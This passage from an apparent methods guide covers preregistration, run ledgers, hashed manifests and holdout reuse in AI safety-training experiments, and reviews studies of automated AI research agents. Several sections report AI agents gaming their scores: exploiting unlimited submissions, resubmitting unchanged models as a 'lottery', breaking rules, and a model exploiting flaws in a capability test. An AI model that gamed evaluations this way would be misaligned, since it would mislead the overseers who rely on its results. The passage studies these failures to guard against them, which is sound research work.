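With 12 templates, a cautious 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors, or 9.4 points, on either side of the estimate. The interval will exclude zero only a little over half the time if the training truly lowers the rate by 10 points, and about nine times in ten if it lowers the rate by 15. A team that wants a better chance of detecting an effect has to write more templates before registering its plan.

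The plan should also state how the interval will be calculated. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to specify in advance what counts as one observation, when they will stop, and how they will handle multiple comparisons. Lin also warns that standard corrections for clustered data are unsuitable when there are few clusters, as there are here with 12 templates.

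When a choice depends on information the team doesn't have yet, Vaccaro allows staged registration, in which researchers register a rule for choosing the next step. One of Vaccaro's examples is adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%. The invented team could register that it will train eight agents per arm instead of five if the spread between runs on the development scenarios exceeds 6 points. The design can then change in response to the data without leaving the team a choice after it sees them.

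### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration protects against selection because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. If the experiment uses a released language model, the researcher can run it privately, see the results, and register a plan afterwards. A signed statement that data collection hasn't begun makes this riskier for the researcher's reputation, but nobody else can verify the statement.

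Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop the experiment on current models, register the full procedure and a description of which future models are eligible, and then run the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company that builds the model can have tuned the experiment to it.

The description of eligible models has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. Otherwise, a researcher who disliked the result on the first model could find a reason to disqualify it. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting limits on things like price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable outputs. The plan should also cover what happens if a company discontinues a family or launches a new one.

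They tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. There was no intervention, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

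The researchers gave each task to 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, in 11 configurations. Some configurations changed the randomness of the outputs or presented ten items at once. Others used leading instructions, such as describing polished wording as possible evidence of AI. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

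| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

Fourteen of the models were already available when the researchers registered the study on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model after that was Grok 4.20. Six of seven configurations that had manipulated the preceding model failed on Grok.

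Failure rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a configuration succeeds by chance. A judge that flipped a coin for each food diary would reach the threshold, picking the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, about 31% of the time. About 69% of its apparent manipulations would then fail on the next attempt, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues found. In their published results, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold on the food diaries, compared with 27% of those that followed a success on the previous model, so knowing what had worked on one model gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage on the next.

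On the peer reviews, manipulation carried over more often than expected by chance. Of the usable combinations that followed a success, 26% crossed the threshold, compared with about 12% of all usable combinations. Four of the six cases that carried over involved presenting ten reviews at once. This calls for caution, because testing on a new model protects less against a distortion that affects many models in the same way.

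The preregistered test also shows how to handle a deviation. All seven manipulated configurations came from GPT-5.4, which was released shortly before the registration and wasn't on its list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, and they published the full results, so readers can check whether it matters. Five configurations had manipulated GPT-5.3, the previous model, and none of them succeeded on Grok 4.20, so the conclusion would have been the same.

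To check that the protocol didn't block real effects along with false ones, the researchers resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as a second measurement with the original model did. The wait for the next eligible model is also short. It would have averaged 14.5 days for someone who registered on a random day during the study period.

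An evaluation on a newer model still needs a registered plan. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who is free to search on the new model will probably find a configuration that works.

### Using the next model to test safety training

In a labelling study, the researcher can send the same prompts to a new model within minutes of its release. A safety training intervention changes the model, so the invented team would have to train the next base model before testing it. Five runs in each arm would again take around 200 GPU-hours, or more if the new model is larger. The team also needs a model it can train, which usually means one with open weights. The waiting time Thomas and colleagues found is for commercial models, so it may not apply.

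The old learning rate may suit the new model badly, so the team could register three learning rates and a rule for choosing among them using the development scenarios. The registration must also state whether the team will reuse the existing training data or generate new trajectories with the new model, and what it will do if the new model is already safe. If the model takes unsafe actions in only 3% of the development scenarios, training can lower that rate by at most 3 percentage points. The team might require an unsafe-action rate of at least 15% in those scenarios, and move on to the next eligible model if the first is below that.

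Thomas and colleagues knew that the effects in their tasks were false, so each failure to carry over counted in favour of their protocol. But the invented team doesn't know whether its training works. If the gain disappears on the new model, the original gain may have been due to selection, or the method may really work on the old model but not on the new one.

To distinguish these explanations, the team can register two tests together, one with new training runs on the old model and one with training runs on the new model. Both tests would use the same previously unused scenarios.

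| New runs on the old model | Runs on the new model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | The method works on both models. |
| Gain | No gain | The method depends on something about the old model, or the training settings didn't suit the new one. |
| No gain | No gain | Most of the gain in development was due to selection. |
| No gain | Gain | One result is a fluke, or the new model learns more from the same data. A third model would help to decide. |

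Real results will be less clear than those in this table. Suppose the unsafe-action rate falls by 12 points on the old model and 5 on the new one. With a standard error of 4.3 points for each, only the first reduction is statistically significant. But if the errors are independent, the difference between the reductions has a standard error of about 6.1 points, so a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance. The registration should therefore include a direct comparison of the two reductions.

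Testing on a new model also doesn't remove luck that comes from the scenarios. If the team designed its training around the confirmatory scenarios, the method might do well on them with any model. If the scenarios were public, the new model could have seen them during its original training. The next-model protocol can therefore supplement a private confirmatory set but can't replace it.

A team that can't wait for a new model can get some of the same protection from two precautions in the sample registration. The seeds come from a lottery draw held after registration, so the team can't have tried those exact runs in advance. The person who holds the confirmatory scenarios can wait to release them until the registration has a public timestamp. The team could still have rehearsed with other seeds and scenarios, but it couldn't have known the result it would report.

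### Objections and replies

Reviews of published studies give another reason to think preregistration is useful even when experiments are easy to run. Anyone can redo such a review with little effort, but Vaccaro notes that registries for these reviews are now widely accepted because authors have so much freedom in choosing which studies and outcomes to include.

One objection to registration is that it discourages exploration. Some important findings about language models came from people who noticed unexpected behaviour, and Vaccaro considers this a legitimate concern. The reply is that researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. A surprising result is also more believable if the researcher reports it as a surprise and then confirms it in a registered study. This seems right for a team with the resources to do both. For a small team, writing a detailed plan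 and running ten confirmatory training runs takes time away from exploration, and it may make sense to publish only the exploratory result and limit the claim to what it supports.

A plan may go out of date because a provider withdraws a model or the team finds that its metric is flawed. Staged registration can deal with changes that the team foresees. For unforeseen changes, the best protection is to record when the team made each decision and what it already knew.

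A good example is an appendix in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), which sorts the study's decisions by when Aggarwal made them. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will rise, and to keep answering questions that it can. The training set had up to 540 invented cases, mostly about things like dice, coins and timers.

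| When Aggarwal made the decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Before the data existed | To include answerable questions in the test, so that a model that declines everything can't score well |
| Before the relevant data, but after other data | To change the mix of prompts in the training data, after an earlier run collapsed on prompts that offered a tool |
| After seeing the results | To accept "RESPONSE:" as well as "DECISION:" at the start of an answer, after reading what the models wrote |

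The last decision made a large difference for one model: 13.2% of its answers counted as unreadable under the strict rule, compared with 0.5% under the looser one. Aggarwal applied both rules to every model and reported both figures. The appendix also lists two incorrect predictions, including that a second stage of training would degrade the outputs.

Aggarwal also dropped a metric chosen in advance, the share of right actions minus the share of wrong ones, which had a target of 42 points. The test had 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, so a model that declined every question would be right 75% of the time and wrong 25% of the time. It would score 50 points and beat the target without understanding anything. This is a good reason to drop the metric, but the paper leaves out the scores, so readers can't see whether the change made the result look better unless they compute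 them from the public model outputs. It would have been simpler to print the scores next to the explanation.

Readers have to trust whoever writes labels like these. Aggarwal says the registration covered the original study but not the later training. The metric for the later training appeared only in the project's own notes, which are weaker evidence than a public timestamp. The labels still help readers see which results to discount, and an author who wanted to mislead would have little reason to list failed predictions.

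**Researchers can run secret pilots before registering a plan.** A team could try hundreds of versions, keep the one that works, and register it as though it were the first. Vaccaro replies that the template asks for the pilot history, and that lying in a public document is riskier than leaving something out of a paper. This will deter some teams, but it doesn't help readers detect one that lies. Evidence the team couldn't have seen in advance is better protection, such as results from a future model, a later draw of random seeds, or scenarios that somebody else holds.

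A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeds. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a website for registering studies, blocks nearly identical submissions, and that the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after a waiting period. Neither measure would stop somebody who used several accounts or websites. They suggest, as a future project, a public list of all registrations for studies with language models, which would make this harder.

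### The run ledger

A registration describes only what the team planned to do, so readers also need a record of every run, including the ones that failed, to check what the team did. The team's launch script should create an entry before each run starts, when nobody knows how the run will turn out. If researchers fill in the record by hand afterwards, they will tend to forget the runs that produced nothing useful.

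Part of the invented team's ledger might look like this:

| Run | Started | Purpose | Outcome | Reason or note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 041 | 3 Dec, 09:12 | Confirmatory, safety data, run 1 of 5 | Finished | |
| 042 | 3 Dec, 09:15 | Confirmatory, safety data, run 2 of 5 | Crashed | The machine lost power. Restarted as 044. |
| 043 | 3 Dec, 09:20 | Confirmatory, neutral data, run 1 of 5 | Finished | |
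| 044 | 3 Dec, 14:26 | Confirmatory, safety data, run 2 of 5 | Finished | Same seed as 042 |
| 045 | 4 Dec, 08:40 | Confirmatory, safety data, run 3 of 5 | Finished | Training became unstable. The run stays in the average. |
| 046 | 4 Dec, 08:55 | Development, stricter filter | Stopped | Somebody had selected the wrong data file. |

The ledger should record when each run finished, when the team first saw its score, and when anyone changed its status. These times matter most when a run fails. If the team marks run 045 as invalid before testing the agent, the reason is probably technical, but if it does so an hour after the agent's score arrives, readers should suspect that the score was the reason.

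A team could quietly delete a run from an ordinary spreadsheet. If each entry instead includes a hash of the previous one, a deletion or later edit breaks the chain. The team could still rebuild the entire chain, so it should publish the latest hash at regular intervals, such as weekly. After that, it can't change earlier entries without contradicting a published hash.

The ledger covers only runs that go through the launch script, so somebody could train an agent on a private machine without the run appearing in the ledger.

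### Manifests, lineage and stored trajectories

Each ledger entry should link to a manifest, a file that identifies everything that went into the run. Besides the model, prompts and settings that the team froze, Lin asks researchers to record the date of each query, the raw outputs, the code and any deviations. Safety training adds the training data, the split and several seeds. Here is an invented manifest for run 044, with shortened hashes:

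```
run:              044 (restart of 042)
started:          2026-12-03 14:26:08 UTC
purpose:          confirmatory, safety data, run 2 of 5
registration:     hash 8c41...
code:             commit 9f3c2e1, no unsaved changes
software:         container hash 51ab...
base model:       weights hash c07e..., 16-bit
split file:       hash 7d10...
training data:    hash e4b8..., 412 trajectories
training:         3 passes, learning rate 0.00001, last checkpoint
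seeds:            data generation 1107, training 58213,
                  sampling 90446, grading 33751
system prompt:    hash 2fd9...
scaffold:         commit 70be4aa, limit of 30 steps
test files:       confirmatory hash b6e3..., routine hash 19c5...
sampling:         temperature 0.7, 3 attempts per scenario
grader:           dated version, instructions hash a83f...,
                  3 verdicts per trajectory

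added at the end
finished:         2026-12-04 11:02:51 UTC
trained weights:  hash 6ae0...
trajectories:     396 saved, hash f512...
interrupted:      2 after three retries
```

The commit identifies an exact version of the code. The note about unsaved changes matters because a researcher can edit a file and start a run without saving the edit as a new version. The commit would then point to code that the run didn't use. The launch script should block a confirmatory run if there are unsaved changes. It should also compare the manifest with the registration and stop if a prompt, data file or setting doesn't match.

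The hash of the training data shows whether two runs used the same file, but not where the examples came from, so the team also needs to record each example's lineage. Suppose the team generated eight trajectories for each of the 120 training scenarios, 960 in total, and 412 passed the filter. For each of the 960, it should store the scenario and template, the model and prompt that produced the trajectory, the seed, the grader's verdicts, the filter version, and any edits. It should keep the rejected trajectories too, because without them nobody can tell what the filter removed.

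Lineage is useful when the team discovers a mistake. Suppose the holder notices after training that template T017 in the training data describes the same situation as a confirmatory template. The team can look up which of the 412 examples came from T017 and which runs used them. It can then report the result with and without the affected confirmatory template, and label this as a decision made after training. Without lineage, the team would have to search the training data by hand or discard the whole test.

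The team should save complete trajectories, including every request, response and tool result, as well as the final scores. Vaccaro recommends this especially for commercial models, which can change under the same version name. Saved trajectories also let others apply a different grader or exclusion rule. The invented team's ten agents produce 3,960 trajectories in the confirmatory test, which would take up only about 4 gigabytes even at a megabyte each.

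In Aggarwal, part of this record is missing for one additional training run. The run has saved outputs for one test but none for the three main test domains, so the table of results for those domains leaves it out. Aggarwal discloses this, and there is no sign that the missing results were bad, but nobody can now check. The other runs show why the full set matters. The first three scored at least 88 on questions about cryptocurrency prices, on a scale where 100 means perfectly distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Aggarwal added three more runs after the first draft, which lowered the minimum to 62.

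Some trajectories may be unsuitable for publication, for example because they contain working attacks or private data. The team can publish hashes of these trajectories and let an outside reviewer see the files. The reviewer can then confirm that the files are the ones the team saved at the time.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

AI developers have begun to publish their own recommendations on documentation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is a guide for outside organisations that test its models. It asks evaluation reports to cover six things:

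- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support
- what the tasks test
- the exact system, including its tools, scaffold and safeguards
- the budget, such as tokens, time, attempts and cost
- how the evaluators tried to bring out the behaviour
- how they checked that the result is valid

OpenAI gives examples of how much these details can matter. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI asks evaluators to explain which results they disqualified, why, and how much the conclusion depends on those exclusions. These explanations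 are especially useful for judging selection, because removing results after reading them can be a legitimate correction or a way to get a preferred answer.

For comparisons between systems, the guide recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and choosing the scaffolds before testing begins. This advice fits the invented team's comparison of two arms. However, OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should measure propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. An unsafe-action rate measures propensity, so the guide only partly applies to safety training.

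Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers how to design, run and report tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on a particular set of evaluations. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company prioritizes deciding what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty. It also recommends documenting each test's configuration so that others can reproduce it, and measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

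Deciding what to measure before testing is the part of this advice closest to preregistration, but if the team keeps its decision private, readers have to take its word for the timing. In its list, OpenAI asks for the number of attempts and retries within an evaluation, but not for a registered plan or a count of the configurations that evaluators tried and abandoned. The invented team could therefore supply everything on the list without mentioning the other 13 candidates.

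## Searching over many candidates without biasing the final test

The pilot history in the sample registration lists 14 candidates, and an automated search can try hundreds. A team can search this widely and still report a fair result if it keeps the scores that guide the search separate from the score it reports.

### How a held-out set wears out

A candidate's score on held-out scenarios is a fair estimate only if the candidate doesn't depend on those scenarios, and in practice it often does. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that researchers rarely use a held-out set only once, because they also use it to tune settings, decide when to stop training and work out what to try next. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests are enough if a team lists all its candidates in advance, but they don't cover candidates the team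 designs in response to earlier scores.

Suppose the invented team makes ten small changes to its training data. None has any real effect, but each shifts the measured unsafe-action rate on the 48 development scenarios up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points (about one scenario). If the team tests the changes separately and picks the best, the apparent gain is about 3 points. If it instead makes the changes one after another, keeping each one that lowers the rate and undoing the others, the lucky shifts add up. Each change then contributes 0.8 points on average, for a total apparent gain of 8 points.

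A held-out set therefore becomes a development set as soon as one of its scores influences a choice.

Dwork and colleagues show how to limit the risk of a badly wrong score when a team reuses a held-out set. Suppose a score on unused scenarios has probability β of being badly wrong. If everything the team has learned from the held-out set fits into *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and each leads to one candidate. The probability that the next score is badly wrong is then at most 2ᵏβ.

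By Hoeffding's inequality, a test with 2,000 independent scenarios has at most a 0.0045% chance of making an agent look more than 5 percentage points safer than it is. After the team has received ten yes-or-no answers about test results, the limit is still only 4.6%. With 72 scenarios, the limit is 70% before the team has received any answers, so it guarantees almost nothing. An exact score also reveals more than a yes-or-no answer. A rate measured on 72 scenarios has 73 possible values, so it reveals about as much as six yes-or-no answers.

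### Separate sets for search, choice and test

The simplest remedy is to give each set of scenarios one job. The invented team could write eight new templates and work like this:

| Job | Scenarios | Who is scored | What the scores may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The 48 development scenarios | Any number of candidates, as often as the team likes | Anything |
| Choice | 48 new scenarios from the eight new templates | Three finalists, once each | Which finalist goes to the test |
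| Test | The 72 confirmatory scenarios | The winner, retrained with new seeds | Nothing |

The choice set helps the team pick a better candidate, but the reported number would be unbiased with the test set alone. Search scores become harder to compare as the search goes on, because a candidate that the team has adjusted twenty times has had more chances to benefit from luck than one it has adjusted twice. The candidate with the top search score may just be the one that best fits the quirks of the 48 search scenarios. None of the three finalists has this advantage on the choice set.

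The winner's score on the choice set is still the highest of three scores, so the team shouldn't report it as the effect of the training. With only 14 candidates, it may be better to skip the choice set and add the eight new templates to the test, which would make the final result more precise.

If the team changes its training in response to a disappointing test result and tests again on the same 72 scenarios, it has turned them into a development set. It will need new templates to test its next claim.

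Sometimes a team has a good reason to test several finalists, for example because one is much cheaper to train. Reporting only the best would inflate the measured gain again, so the team should report all of them and correct for the number of attempts. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of finalists. With three finalists and 12 templates, each interval extends 2.82 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 2.20. At the sample registration's standard error of 4.3 points, that is about 12 points instead of 9.4. The correction widens the intervals without moving their centres, so the best finalist's measured gain will still be too high on average.

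Testing in a fixed order avoids the wider intervals. The team ranks the finalists on the choice set, registers the order, and tests the top one at the full 5% level. It makes a claim about the next finalist only if the one before it passed. The team can make a false claim only if the first useless finalist in the order passes, and the chance of that is 5%.

### Revealing less with each score

A team that can't keep writing new scenarios can try to make one hidden set last longer. The obvious step is to limit the number of scores. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, limits how often participants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores. It also keeps part of the test data for a final ranking, separate from the public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that the worst-case error of a public leaderboard like this grows with the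 square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could make it ten times larger.

The **reusable holdout** of Dwork and colleagues controls what each answer reveals. Their main version, called Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the researcher and the hidden set. For the invented team, it would work as follows:

1. The team develops a candidate freely on its development scenarios and submits it.
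2. The algorithm compares the candidate's unsafe-action rate on the development scenarios with its rate on the hidden ones.
3. If the two are close, it confirms that they are close and reveals nothing else.
4. If they are far apart, it returns a rate with carefully calibrated random noise added.

Each confirmation reveals very little about the hidden scenarios, so the team can ask for many confirmations. If the hidden set contains *n* independent scenarios, the number of checks can be exponential in *n*, as long as the number of candidates that fail the comparison is at most quadratic in *n*. The noise limits how much a failure reveals about any single scenario.

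Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is the unsafe-action rate on the hidden set below 20%?" It relies on most answers being as expected, because a long list of mostly expected answers takes few bits to describe. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes another method that gives only yes-or-no answers. It covers a wider class of hypotheses than the reusable holdout and is meant for confirming hypotheses before publication, after the researcher has explored other data.

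The **Ladder** of Blum and Hardt is simpler still. The holder of the hidden set chooses a step size η and publishes a new score only when a submission beats the current published score by more than η. It rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it publishes the old score again. Here is an invented run with 72 hidden scenarios and a step of 5 points:

| Submission | Measured unsafe-action rate | Rate to beat | Published rate |
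|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 30.6% | – | 30% |
| Candidate 1 | 27.8% | 25% | 30% |
| Candidate 2 | 23.6% | 25% | 25% |
| Candidate 3 | 20.8% | 20% | 25% |
| Candidate 4 | 18.1% | 20% | 20% |

The team never learns that candidate 1 did slightly better than the untrained agent, so it can't build on a difference that was probably luck. The published rate can also fall only a limited number of times, because it drops by a whole step each time. This keeps the history short, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) confirms that the Ladder's guarantee depends on its length.

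The guarantee covers the best result so far, not every candidate. With *k* submissions and *n* independent scenarios, and a suitable step size, the published score stays within roughly

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

of the true rate of the best candidate submitted, up to a constant. The error therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log *k* / *n*), even if the researcher fixes all the candidates in advance.

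The theorem's constants matter for small tests. With 14 submissions and a step of 5 points, it requires more than 30,000 independent scenarios to guarantee an error of at most 10 points with at least 95% probability. This is a worst-case figure, and the Ladder does much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard, Kaggle's quickly became inaccurate while theirs showed only a small bias. On the submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the two gave nearly the same ranking, but there was little overfitting in that competition.

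Running several searches in parallel weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A team with nine automated agents should therefore have them share one ladder.

Neither theorem gives the invented team a useful guarantee, because its hidden scenarios are few and share templates. Publishing only clear improvements is still a sensible way to manage a choice set, but the final claim needs scenarios for which the team has never received a score.

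### An automated search with unlimited scoring

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, let nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents do research on their own. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one, which is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

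(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's score).

A value of 0 means the strong student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a total of 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents had no access to the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service an unlimited number of times.

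Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set. In the extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the process. As in the example of the ten useless changes, each round built on the luck of the one before. The 0.97 is therefore the top score of a long search, measured on data that guided the search. The human figure of 0.23 was also a best result, but it came from a much shorter search.

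Wen and colleagues report that capping submissions suppressed gaming only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours. With any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but kept gaming in the same ways.

Tests on new data are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how two of the agents' methods performed at checking mathematical solutions and computer code, with changes allowed only to the settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

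Luck on the original test set can't explain a score of 0.94 on a different one, so at least the best method produced a real gain. The size of that gain depended heavily on the dataset, as the difference between 0.94 and 0.47 shows.

The last test applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The method's best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think they failed to draw out what the model knew. The method uses the strong model's preferences to correct the weak teacher's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to be useful. They had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and hadn't tried letting it reason first. They also say the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular datasets and models they work with.

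The result is also consistent with a selection effect. Picking the highest scores from a long search favours methods that were lucky or that suit the search setting unusually well, and neither advantage carries over to a new setting. The good results on mathematics make it unlikely that luck alone explains the high scores, but the method tested in production may not have been the one that scored 0.97. Anthropic calls the production method the agents' most effective, whereas Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78.

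Retraining the method on the original small models with new seeds and scoring it on new chat examples could separate these explanations. If the score stayed near 0.78, the production failure would be a problem of transfer. If it fell sharply, selection would have inflated the original score.

### An automated search with an untouched final test

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) kept the three jobs separate. It covered ten failures, including deception, following malicious instructions hidden in data, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score.

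| Job | What the study used | What the scores decided |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Three to five public benchmarks per failure | What the agents tried next, and each method's place on the leaderboard |
| Choice | One benchmark that the agents never saw | Which of the leading methods went on |
| Test | Audits with Petri, and trials on larger models | Nothing |

Petri is a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested. A judge then rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Because the auditor invents the scenarios, none of them appear in the benchmarks.

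For each search benchmark, the agents saw the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score).

The overall search score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, so a method couldn't win by doing very well on a single benchmark. Methods that significantly damaged general abilities were disqualified.

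Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper describing its method, its data and why it expected the method to work. The system froze this text before anyone saw a result and published it unchanged with the score, so the agents couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitor checked that the code matched the description. Freezing the papers doesn't prevent selection among methods, but it lets readers see how many methods there were, as a run ledger would.

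The agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods per failure. The winning methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). On the hidden benchmark, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues used that method for the comparison rather than the finalist chosen using the hidden benchmark, so choosing among finalists didn't inflate the result. In the Petri audits, the selected methods were safer than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The same was true on models up to 4.7 times as large.

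Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' top score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

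On average, the top scorer among 150 equally good methods scores about 2.65 standard errors too high. Suppose, for example, that every method really closes half the gap on four benchmarks. Each benchmark has 200 questions, about the average in the study, and the untrained model scores 50%. The standard error of the overall search score is then about 3 points, so the top scorer would appear to close about 58% of the gap instead of 50%. Differences between training runs would add more noise. Errors of this size couldn't make ineffective methods score 82%, the result for deception, but they could easily change which of several good methods ranks first.

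### How much the top of the leaderboard means

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues compared the leaderboard with the final test. For each of two failures, they audited four methods: one near the bottom of the leaderboard, one at the 10th percentile, one near the middle, and the winner. Lower scores are safer.

| Failure | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
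|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Middling methods achieved almost all of the improvement that the winners did. For prompt injection (the failure involving hidden instructions), a middling method gained 6.2 points and the winner 6.6. For deception, the winner did no better than a middling method. The search scores didn't reveal this difference between the two failures, since the winners had closed 82% of the gap on deception and 79% on prompt injection.

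The paper offers three possible explanations. The benchmarks may produce only limited general improvement, the small models may already be about as safe as such brief training can make them, or steady returns may look flat when plotted this way. Selection is a fourth possible explanation, because if luck accounts for much of the difference between a middling method and the winner, an independent audit should find little difference between them. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle the question, and Chen and colleagues present it as open.

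When the search for prompt injection used only one benchmark, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It generalised only partially to three benchmarks not used in the search, closing 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two. A larger experiment on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into harmful answers) was more discouraging. Three groups of agents each searched on a different benchmark, and none of the three winners showed an average change of more than 0.03 on the benchmarks not used in its search.

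New questions from the same benchmark might not have revealed this problem, because a method can learn patterns that hold throughout one benchmark but have little to do with safety elsewhere. The hypothetical team faces the same risk if one person writes all its templates. Ideally, somebody else would write the templates for the choice set.

### Repeated submissions and noisy pass marks

Chen and colleagues searched for cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Agents in both studies also broke rules in other ways.

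A leaderboard that keeps each method's best score rewards repeated submissions. Someone who scores the same model five times and keeps the best result gains 1.16 standard errors on average if the errors are independent. Telling agents to care about the hidden test doesn't change that incentive. It is better to average all of a method's scores, so that resubmitting it makes its score more accurate. The scoring service can recognise an unchanged model by its hash, but it also needs to catch copies with trivial changes, such as a new seed.

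Pass marks need the same attention, because a search will also find methods that pass by luck. In the main study, Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if its confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lower the score by about 11 points and still pass. The winning methods for all ten failures made the model worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged.

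In two week-long searches on larger models, the winning methods only just met the limit on refusing harmless requests. The searches rejected methods that refused significantly more of these requests than the untrained model. A method passed if the lower end of its interval for refusals was no higher than a fixed limit. This limit was 1.024 for the 32-billion-parameter model, where the winner's interval began at 1.024, and 1.005 for the 72-billion-parameter model, where the winner's interval began at 1.004. On the smaller model, every submission that scored between the winner and the highest scorer failed this check. A team should therefore measure the winner's refusals and general abilities again on new data, along with its safety.

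Petri scores guided the larger searches, as well as a trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trial's winner closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because the same scores determined the winner among more than 50 attempts. An audit tool that works well as a final test in one experiment can't serve as one in an experiment where the agents are optimising its scores.

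### Choosing on validation data and reporting on new categories

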